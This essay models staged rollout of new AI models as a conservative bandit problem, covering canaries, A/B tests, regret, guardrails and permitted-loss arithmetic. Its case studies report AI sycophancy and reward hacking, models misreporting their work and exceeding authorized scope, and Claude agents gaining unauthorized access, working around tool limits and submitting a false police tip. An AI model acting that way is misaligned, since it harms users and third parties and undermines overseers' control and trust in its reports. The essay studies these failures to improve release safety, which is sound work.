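# Conservative bandit methods as a model for staged rollout of new AI models

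## Staged rollout and the bandit problem

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of its software to a growing share of users or requests, deciding before each increase whether to proceed. When a company that runs an AI model has a new version ready and the old one still works, it must send each request to one or the other. Switching all requests at once gives users any improvement immediately, but it also exposes them all to any fault. The company can avoid that risk by keeping every request on the old version, but then it never learns how the new one behaves with real users. Bandit algorithms, a family of methods from statistics and machine learning, address the same trade-off between using what works and trying what might work better. Conservative bandit algorithms also limit the loss that trying new options can cause.

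Survey data give this caution some basis. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a production system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Within that group, 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the old model. Many of those failures may have had little to do with the new model's quality, since engineers fit prompts and tools to the model they start with, and the survey did not ask which parts needed rework. But when deciding where to send traffic, how often replacements fail matters more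 than why they fail.

### Canaries, A/B tests and shadow traffic

Software engineers had terms for cautious release long before language models. A canary is a small share of live traffic sent to the new version so that engineers can find faults before wider release. *Use canary traffic shifting*, from the instructions for a model-hosting service on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the procedure. The operator starts a second fleet of servers running the new model and sends it part of the traffic, say 25%. During a "baking period", automatic alarms then monitor measures the operator chose beforehand. If an alarm trips, all traffic returns to the old fleet, which is still running; this is called a rollback. If no alarm trips, the rest of the traffic moves to the new fleet in one step, and the old fleet shuts down after a final wait.

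The sample configuration in those instructions has a baking period of ten minutes and a limit of thirty minutes for the whole deployment. Ten minutes is long enough to notice server crashes or slow responses, but probably too short to reveal that a model gives slightly worse legal summaries.

An A/B test randomly assigns some users to the old version (the control group) and others to the new one (the treatment group), then compares the results. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a system at Uber that runs such a test during a staged rollout. In their example, the new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users in five one-day stages. On the first day, another 1% of users form the control group. The remaining 98% also get the old version, but their data are left out of the analysis. Zhao and colleagues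 keep the two groups equal in size because, when the proportions change from day to day, pooled data can show a difference in the wrong direction (Simpson's paradox). On day four the two groups include every user, and on day five there is no control group.

A/B tests and staged rollouts use some of the same methods for different purposes. According to the Uber team, a standard A/B test measures whether a feature succeeds, and analysts look at the result once, at the end. During a staged rollout, the system checks continuously whether the feature is making anything worse, so that it can stop the release early. A feature that has passed an A/B test may still need a staged rollout. If the company ran the test in a couple of cities and then releases the feature everywhere, most of the people who receive it live in places where nobody tested it.

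Shadow traffic is more cautious than a canary or an A/B test. The new version answers copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers, so the new version's bad answers cannot harm them. Engineers also get both versions' replies to the same request, which the other two methods do not provide. However, they cannot observe how users would react to the new version, because users cannot click on, correct or abandon an answer they never see, and in a long conversation their next message responds to what the old version wrote. Shadow traffic therefore works well only for qualities that a program or a reviewer can score from the text alone.

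### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide which to play on each pull. In the general form, a learner chooses one option, or arm, in each round and receives a numerical reward, but does not find out what reward the other arms would have given. The problem is hard because the learner has to use a round on an arm to learn about it.

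Regret, the standard measure of a learner's performance, is the total reward it lost by not always using the best arm. With luck averaged out, each arm adds to the total the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's, multiplied by the number of times the learner chose it. Suppose a reward is 1 for a successful answer and 0 for a failure, the old version succeeds 80% of the time, and the new version gets 1,000 of 10,000 requests. If the new version's true success rate is 70%, the regret is 1,000 × 0.10, or 100 successes. If its true rate is 82%, the regret is 9,000 × 0.02, or 180 successes, all lost by cautiously keeping most requests on the old version. Regret measures the loss from using a worse version and the loss from holding back a better one on the same scale, which release engineers' usual measures (crashes, alarms, complaints) do not do.

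The learner has only averages from the rounds so far, not the true rates, so it uses confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range around the observed average, built by a method that captures the true mean with a stated high probability. For rewards of 0 or 1, a standard 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / (2n)) on either side of the average after n observations. This distance shrinks with the square root of n, from about 14 percentage points after 100 requests to 1.4 points after 10,000.

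The best-known bandit algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), uses only the top end of each interval. In every round it picks the arm with the highest mean that is still plausible given the data. An arm can be picked because its record is good, or because its record is so short that it might be good. In the second case, picking the arm produces data that shrinks its interval, and the algorithm then either keeps picking it or favors other arms.

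Under this rule, a new model version starts with 100% of traffic, whereas a staged rollout would start it at 1%. The old version has served so many requests that its interval is very narrow, around 80%. The new one has served none, so its highest plausible success rate is 100%, and UCB sends it every request until the top of its interval falls below 80%. With the interval above and a true rate of 70%, that takes roughly 185 requests and loses about 18 successes compared with the old version. With a true rate of 78%, it takes about 4,600 requests and loses 92. The smaller fault loses fewer successes per request but takes so much longer to detect that it loses more in total. Real implementations need wider intervals, since the guarantee has to hold in every round at once, and this can make the counts several times larger.

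A loss of 92 successes might not matter to a large service. At a million requests a day, 4,600 requests pass in under seven minutes. But basic UCB assumes that each reward arrives before the next choice. If success means that the user comes back tomorrow, the service sends a full day's traffic to the new version before the first result comes in, and at a true rate of 78% it loses 20,000 successes instead of 92.

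### From rollout to bandit

Staged rollout closely resembles a bandit problem. The old version is the baseline, which the bandit literature calls the default arm, and the new version is an arm with an unknown mean. Each request is a round, and whatever the company records about the answer is the reward. A release engineer normally sets the new version's share of traffic by hand, but in a bandit that share results from choosing a version for each request. Since there is usually only one new version at a time, much of the theory about sorting through many arms is unnecessary, and the remaining questions are whether to move traffic to the new version and how fast.

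The bandit model fits staged rollout only loosely in places. Companies generally assign models by user rather than by request, so that a person does not get two different models in one afternoon, and the Uber schedule is also based on users. Shadow traffic gives the company an advantage over a bandit learner, which sees only the result of the arm it chose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) points to earlier work on learners that see every option's result in each round. Such a learner can keep its loss against a fixed default to a constant, with essentially no extra regret against the best option. A learner that sees only the result of its own choice must accept much more regret for the same protection. A company should therefore probably test whatever it can in shadow traffic before serving the new model to users.

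### A limit on what learning may cost

The same work introduces the conservative version of the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a little each time somebody clicks on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years. The manager suspects that another design would earn considerably more and would like a bandit algorithm to find it, but knows that standard algorithms experiment "wildly" at the start. Zonlex needs cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

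The usual approach is an A/B test on 10% of the traffic. This is a crude way to stay within the limit, since even a page that earned nothing would cost only a tenth of revenue. Wu and colleagues object that when two designs differ only slightly, finding the better one can take a very long time, and that stopping early gives up the possible gain. Another approach is to run only the old page until the company has enough money to cover any later losses, and then explore freely. That also works, but the company spends all that time running a page it suspects is inferior.

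The conservative constraint limits the loss itself. At every moment, total reward so far must be at least 90% of what the old page would have earned by then, or more generally a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward, where α is the permitted loss. The Conservative UCB method can guarantee this without knowing the new arm's mean because it works from pessimistic estimates. In the earlier example, a version that succeeds 70% of the time against the old one's 80% loses an eighth of the reward on each request it serves. If the company knew this, it could send that version 80% of all traffic, rather than a fixed 10%, and still lose only 10% overall. It would have no reason to do so with a version it knew was worse, but the same arithmetic lets a version of uncertain quality receive far more traffic than a cap on exposure would allow, so the company can find out sooner whether it is better.

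The words "at every moment" also matter, because a rule that applied only at the end of the year would let Zonlex lose half its revenue in January and earn it back by December, and the company could go out of business in between. For an AI service, running out of cash is less of a risk than losing users, who may leave after a bad week and never see the recovery.

### How long a version lasts

Exploration lowers reward at first and improves it only on the requests that remain. The horizon is the number of rounds over which the learner counts its reward, and in a rollout it runs until the next version takes over. Wu and colleagues prove that, for their algorithm, the constraint adds an amount of regret that barely grows as the horizon lengthens. Averaged over the five years for which Zonlex plans, the added regret is almost negligible, but over a few weeks it may not be.

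*Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from the software company Vercel that give AI models a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. Vercel is a vendor, and the data come from its own gateway, a service that sits between applications and model providers and makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch faster than most. An earlier edition of the data, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, reported that the average high-volume workload used more than 30 distinct models.

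Data from a second vendor, Databricks, support the same conclusion. Databricks publishes an index of the traffic that thousands of enterprises send through its gateway. According to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an AI-written news summary, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of the gateway's proprietary-model tokens (units of text) in six weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6% over the same period while holding first place on Databricks's coding benchmark.

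Both indexes track customers moving between models, not how long a laboratory keeps one version in service. The VentureBeat survey suggests that many models inside finished applications last far longer than six weeks, since only 47% of respondents saw a production model replaced in a year. This is presumably partly because of the work involved. Of those whose companies did swap models, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change of model. Six weeks is therefore best read as the short end of the range.

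When a version is in service for only a few weeks, the pace of the rollout largely determines how much users gain from a good one. On the five-stage Uber schedule, with one day per stage, users miss the equivalent of 3.24 full days of the new version, or about 8% of the possible gain over a six-week life. With one week per stage, they miss 3.24 weeks out of six, or 54%. For a version that stays in service for a year, the same slow schedule loses only 6%. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, the software company's guide for moving its AI features to newer models, allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider, including validation, testing and staged rollout, and one to two months for a complex one. A simple update fits easily within a six-week life, but a complex one might finish after the new model is already out of date.

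## Choosing the baseline, the measure of success and the permitted loss

The operator of a conservative bandit has to supply a baseline, a reward and a value for α before the algorithm can send any requests to a new model. If the operator chooses one of these badly, the guarantee still holds mathematically, but it limits the wrong loss.

### The baseline

The obvious baseline is the version now in service, but a product's name does not identify a single version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, at the time a main model in ChatGPT. The baseline therefore has to be a dated snapshot that the company can still run. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, for example, it compared the August 15 version with the October 3 version.

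Both versions also have to be measured the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier reports, because policies, graders and test sets change. The company therefore has to run the old model again to get a usable baseline.

Companies that rent a model from a provider may not have a fixed baseline. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Ordinary randomness could explain one such case, but the paper also cites Anthropic's account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to the same model. A mediocre new version would have looked good compared with a baseline degraded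 by those errors.

The conservative constraint also depends on the baseline's mean reward. Wu and colleagues first assume that the learner knows it, which they consider reasonable for an option with a long record. Suppose the baseline succeeds 80% of the time and α is 0.05, so that success may fall by 4 percentage points. After a million recorded results, a 95% confidence interval for a rate near 80% extends only about 0.08 points on either side of the observed average, which hardly matters. After 10,000 results it extends about 0.8 points, a fifth of the permitted drop. (The formula given earlier produces wider intervals because it has to hold for any success rate.)

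If the old version's mean is unknown, the learner has to estimate it. To be safe, it has to assume that the old version is as good as the data allow, since a better baseline makes the constraint harder to meet. Estimating the mean increases the part of Wu and colleagues' regret bound that is due to the constraint by at most a sixth, and in their simulations the learner performed about equally well whether the mean was known or estimated. An AI service probably has to estimate the mean anyway, because its users' requests change. A success rate from August may not apply in September, when students return. A control group that stays on the old version, like Uber's, lets the company measure both versions on the same days.

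The operator must also decide when to start counting. The budget is the total reward to date minus the required minimum. In the example above, each request that the old version serves adds 0.04 successes to the budget. If the new version always failed, each request it served would subtract 0.76. If counting starts at launch, the budget is empty, and the old version has to serve 19 requests for every one that the algorithm sends to the untried new version. The new version therefore begins with 5% of traffic, the same fraction as α.

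Now suppose that the service handles a million requests a day and the count starts 30 days before launch. The budget on launch day is then 1.2 million successes. A new version that failed every time could take all the traffic for more than a day and a half without breaking the constraint. Zonlex could have built such a reserve by running only its old page at first, a strategy that Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. Backdating the count gives an AI service the same reserve without the wait. In a rollout, though, the count should start at launch, because last month's good answers don't help someone who gets a bad one today.

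### What to count as success

User ratings come from the people the service is for, but most answers never get one. If users rate one answer in 200, a company needs two million requests to collect 10,000 ratings, and the users who leave them may not be typical. Ratings also reflect first impressions, so a user can approve of advice about a contract that turns out to be wrong a month later. A company can measure return visits for all users, but this takes days or weeks, and people may come back out of dependence as well as satisfaction.

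Where a task has a checkable result, such as whether code passes its tests, the company can count completed tasks instead. Most conversations have no such test, and the model's own report is a poor substitute. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives deception rates on coding tasks of 47% for the older reasoning model o3 and 17% for its successor. Deception here includes misreporting what the model did. If the reward counted every task that the model reported as done, it would inflate the older model's score more, and a real improvement could register as a loss.

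An automated grader, usually another language model, can score every answer within seconds, but it is not always accurate. When OpenAI checked its factuality grader against human judgments, they agreed 75% of the time. Researchers who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans, so its true accuracy was probably higher than 75%.

If a grader marks 25% of successes as failures and 25% of failures as successes, a true success rate p is measured as 0.25 + 0.5p. A model that succeeds 80% of the time then scores 65%, and measured differences between models are half their true size. With α at 0.05, the measured rate may fall from 65% to 61.75%, which corresponds to a fall in the true rate from 80% to 73.5%. A company that meant to limit its loss to 5% would therefore allow a loss of about 8%.

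In a side-by-side comparison, a user or reviewer sees both versions' answers to the same request and picks one. This removes the noise caused by some requests being harder than others. However, the conservative constraint needs a number for each request, and a preference only ranks two answers. A version can therefore win with a wrong answer if the other version's answer is worse.

In practice, companies mix these signals. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each request. OpenAI continuously trained it on measured correctness, when users switched models, and which responses they preferred, so user behavior was already helping to direct live traffic, as in a bandit.

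### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update. The company's longer account, published on May 2, explains how the update came to be released.

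OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

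When the update was then reviewed, offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new version. Because thumbs ratings had helped both to train the model and to judge it, the A/B test was a weak check on errors in those ratings.

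Before each launch, expert testers talk with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good numbers. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Press reports differ from OpenAI's account of what the testers said. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly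 flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the newspaper is right, the company knew about the problem before launch and gave it too little weight. Willison (2025), a software developer commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks that even on the company's own version of events, the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on "vibe checks".

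After the rollout, OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, the fault was clear. To reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

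A conservative bandit with the same reward would not have prevented any of this. Users preferred the new version's answers and came back more often, so the budget would have grown as the new version served more requests, and the algorithm would have moved traffic to it faster. A smaller α would have made no difference, because the constraint only protects against drops in measured reward, not against harms the reward leaves out.

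Slower stages might have helped more. Users were posting examples of the fault, and Fortune quotes one in which the chatbot encouraged somebody who claimed to be God. A stage limited to 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have reached 25 million people, surely enough to produce such posts while the other 95% still had the old version.

### Why approval misleads

OpenAI's explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the Fortune article, the journalist Kelsey Piper guesses that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", after the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but sold badly. People can prefer a sweeter drink at the first sip and find it unpleasant by the end of the can. If they react to flattery the same way, a short A/B test will favor it.

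*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The paper proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question endorse the user's mistake, but 50% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training makes the high-scoring answers more common, so the model endorses the mistake more often. This can happen even if raters don't prefer flattery in general, as long as agreement is somewhat more common among the answers they like best.

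*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, describes how a model can learn to treat comforting people and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing when preference labels reward affirmation. This is most dangerous for users who are losing touch with reality, since they may take ordinary supportive language as confirmation of their beliefs.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds similar evidence in live use, from thumbs ratings given by users of Anthropic's Claude. Interactions flagged for moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" (a risk of undermining the user's own judgment or agency) had a higher share of thumbs-up than interactions overall. The paper does not establish that users preferred the harmful part, because ratings applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The correlation alone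 is still a problem for a rollout, because a new version could raise its measured reward by producing more such conversations.

A likable style can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief. A company that measured only ratings might see the benefit of the warmer style and miss the errors.

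*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the closest thing to a rollout experiment. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction from users, then used the prediction as a training reward. They randomly assigned users of a live chat service to a baseline or to one of two new versions, which gave the prediction moderate or heavy weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions increased with the weight given to the prediction. On reading the responses, however, the researchers found that the most heavily optimized version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its designers did not intend. A bandit with Love reactions as its reward would have sent the most traffic to that version.

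The same bias can work against a fix. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports that many users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025. Some described losing a friend overnight, but others complained about broken workflows, so sycophancy was not the only issue. Still, an algorithm that followed user ratings that week might well have returned traffic to the more flattering model.

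### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse, even if the main measure improves. The operator sets separate limits for sycophancy and factual errors because, if they were included in the reward, a gain elsewhere could offset an increase in either.

Chishti and colleagues propose this for companies that build on other firms' models. In their example, an update to a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce valid formatting every time, and cause no security violations. They tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable from one model to another, while tasks with structured output often broke. The trial was small and mostly manual, so it can't tell anyone how common such failures are, but it did find faults that an overall pass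 rate would have blurred. (An average can also hide losses on one kind of request, which calls for different methods.)

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

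Within months, OpenAI was testing for sycophancy. Its GPT-5 report gives the new main model an offline sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so the offline result may partly reflect training for the test. The drop in live traffic is better evidence, but if it was measured with a similar grader, that grader would miss similar cases.

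The promise to block launches faced a harder test in September 2026, when OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up on tasks too early, but was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done and pressed ahead without asking permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized scope and one of reporting its actions.

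This case shows how guardrails should work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. If OpenAI had used a single score for completed tasks, the model's extra persistence would have counted as a gain, and its overstepping might not have counted at all. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI would now stop a model that was merely flattering, since unauthorized actions are a more obvious danger than flattery. OpenAI also had other reasons to become stricter. It introduced new blocking evaluations before internal use of GPT-6 Astra after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and because of the model's hacking ability.

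Even explicit guardrails leave room for judgment. The GPT-5 report lists statistically significant declines in the main model's performance on two categories of disallowed content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI released the model after its researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. On the hate speech, an existing model did about as badly. The release may have been reasonable, but a company that decides what is acceptable after seeing the results can excuse almost any decline. It is safer to set the limits, and decide who may override them, before the rollout starts.

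Adding guardrails without limit also causes problems, because each one can raise a false alarm. If a company watches 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless release is 64%. Strict thresholds can also fail a model by chance. A model that formats 99.9% of its answers correctly will fail about 63% of the time if the threshold requires perfect formatting on 1,000 requests. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, and that the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in the next.

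### The permitted loss

For Zonlex, the fictional company with the landing page, a permitted loss of 10% has a plain meaning because the reward is money. An AI service more often counts successful answers, while the harm comes from the failures. If the baseline fails at rate q, the conservative constraint lets success fall from 1 − q to (1 − α)(1 − q). Failures may therefore rise from q to q + α(1 − q). With α at 0.05, this gives:

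| Baseline success rate | Baseline failure rate | Permitted failure rate | Permitted increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 24% | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 5% | 9.75% | 1.95 times |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 5.95 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 times |

The same α allows a larger proportional increase in failures when the baseline is better, so a company that keeps α fixed as its models improve weakens its protection. With α = 0.05, users could see six failures for every five they saw before if the baseline succeeds 80% of the time, but almost six for every one if it succeeds 99% of the time. Users of the 99% baseline have also probably stopped checking the answers.

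For harms, then, the limit should be on failures. The company can require that total failures stay below 1 + β times what the baseline would have produced. If β is 0.2, the failure rate may rise from 20% to 24%, or from 1% to 1.2%. The same algorithm can enforce this limit if the operator converts β into α with the formula α = βq/(1 − q), where q is the baseline's failure rate. For a baseline with 80% success, α is 0.05, as before, but at 99% it is about 0.002.

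The tighter limit raises the worst-case bound on regret and makes measurement harder. In the bound of Wu and colleagues, the regret that the constraint adds is proportional to 1/α, so it grows about 25-fold for the service at 99%. By the usual formula for a test with 5% significance and 80% power, telling a failure rate of 5.95% from one of 1% takes about 210 requests per version, and telling 1.2% from 1% takes about 43,000. A service with a million requests a day and an automated grader can collect the larger sample in a couple of hours, but a specialized product with a few hundred users might never collect it.

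A limit set as a fraction of total reward is probably good enough for dull summaries or clumsy phrasing, where a gain on one request can fairly offset a loss on another, but a wrong drug dose needs its own count and its own limit. If the baseline has never caused a particular harm, the limit can't be a percentage increase, so the company has to set an absolute number. For the worst harms that number is zero, and the company should not use live traffic to test whether the new model meets it.

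## Risks to settle before any user is exposed

A canary catches faults that are common enough to appear in a small share of traffic and that engineers can recognize before the next stage begins. These usually include crashes, broken formatting and unwanted refusals. If a new version garbles one answer in a thousand, a canary of 100,000 requests will contain about 100 garbled answers. Some of the worst harms are too rare or come to light too late for a canary to catch, so a company has to look for them before it sends the new version any live traffic.

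### What a clean canary rules out

Suppose a canary serves m requests without a given kind of incident. If each request independently has the same small probability p of causing one, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^m. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is about 3/m, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million clean requests, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most three in a million. At a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow up to 3,000 incidents a day.

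The true rate may of course be zero. But a clean canary is weak evidence for that, since a canary of a million requests will often miss faults that matter at full scale:

| True rate | Incidents per day at a billion requests | Chance that a million-request canary contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 10% |
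| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1% |

Running the canary for longer adds evidence slowly. To show that a billion daily requests cause at most one incident a day, the company needs three billion requests without an incident. A 1% canary serves ten million requests a day, so this would take 300 days, about seven times the six-week life that Vercel's figures suggest for a model.

The rule also assumes that reviewers and software catch every incident. If they catch only 30%, a million requests with no detected incidents are compatible with 10,000 incidents a day. The rule also assumes that later requests carry the same risk as those in the canary, which can be badly wrong when harm depends on unusual circumstances.

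Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows both problems. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems in three security tests. It had found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The scan left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then filtered roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

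The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million, is close to meaningless as a forecast. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. We can learn little from the other transcripts about what a model will do the next time those conditions arise.

Engineers can exploit this dependence on circumstances by deliberately creating the dangerous conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately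 allowed internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate of about one in five is not an estimate for the public product. But the test needed only 43 runs to expose a behavior that might never have appeared in millions of ordinary requests.

### Severe, irreversible and delayed harm

A conservative constraint on average reward handles such harms badly even when they show up in the data. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent (a model that acts, for instance by running commands or filling in forms) gets the same 0 for deleting a customer's database as for writing a clumsy summary. In the earlier example, with a baseline of 80% and a permitted loss of 5%, 19 requests to the old version make up for either failure.

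The company could instead include the harm in the reward, counting an emptied bank account as minus 10,000. This would make the simple confidence interval nearly useless, because its width is proportional to the range of possible rewards and would grow about 10,000 times. To estimate the mean to within 0.04, the drop the constraint permits, the learner would need about 115 billion requests, or more than 300 years at a million a day. It would need far fewer with an interval that accounts for how rarely the large loss occurs, or if the company counted incidents separately. By the rule of three, 750,000 requests without an emptied account would limit the average loss from emptied accounts to 0.04 per request.

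Even with perfect measurement, the constraint would permit too much harm. At a million requests a day, a permitted average loss of 0.04 per request adds up to 40,000 a day, so a new version that otherwise matched the old one could empty four accounts every day it stayed in service. If it also wrote better summaries, those gains would offset some of the loss, and the constraint would allow it to empty even more accounts.

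Teams usually respond to a bad release by rolling it back, but rollback only changes which model handles later requests. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring an earlier configuration cannot reverse what an agent has already done outside the system. An agent's bad action takes effect directly, while a chatbot's bad answer sometimes does no harm because the reader ignores it.

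Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That was partly luck, since sending later requests to an older model would not have withdrawn the form or closed the server connection.

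One such case also shows how late a harm can surface. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days later. A rollout begun on July 18 on Uber's five-day schedule would have reached every user almost eleven weeks before that notification.

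The algorithm counts a harmful answer as a success until the harm is discovered. A version that gives plausible but wrong tax advice would build up its budget and gain traffic all spring, and users would receive the penalties in the autumn. Waiting for outcomes before each traffic increase doesn't work if the version will be out of service by then. The company has to find such errors before release, for example by asking tax experts to check the answers.

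The most useful protection against irreversible actions is a check that runs before they happen. Lonkar's framework has mandatory checks, such as tool permissions, spending limits and required human approvals, that no gain in average score can offset. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for security evaluations that separates a model's acceptable actions from suspect ones. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a check will miss some cases, but it prevents harm in those it catches, whereas an alarm in a staged rollout goes off only after someone has been harmed.

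### Offline evaluation

Offline evaluation is the cheapest screen and the only one in which the company chooses the requests. Engineers can include requests that are rare in live traffic, repeat the same one a hundred times, and give both versions the same set. Using the same set reveals what Chishti and colleagues call negative flips, which are tasks that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A rise in success from 80% to 82% might consist of 6% of tasks fixed and 4% newly broken, leaving users who rely on the broken tasks worse off despite the higher average.

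Nobody knows how to prove that a set of prompts covers enough of the possible inputs. Testers of conventional software have structured ways to divide up inputs, but Chishti and colleagues note that no comparable measure of coverage exists for natural language. Outputs also vary randomly between runs, so a prompt that fails 10% of the time will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

The evaluation itself may also be faulty. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a correction, made 19 days after the release, to the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions. OpenAI had misconfigured the original evaluation. Running more questions through a misconfigured test makes the result more precise but does not remove the error.

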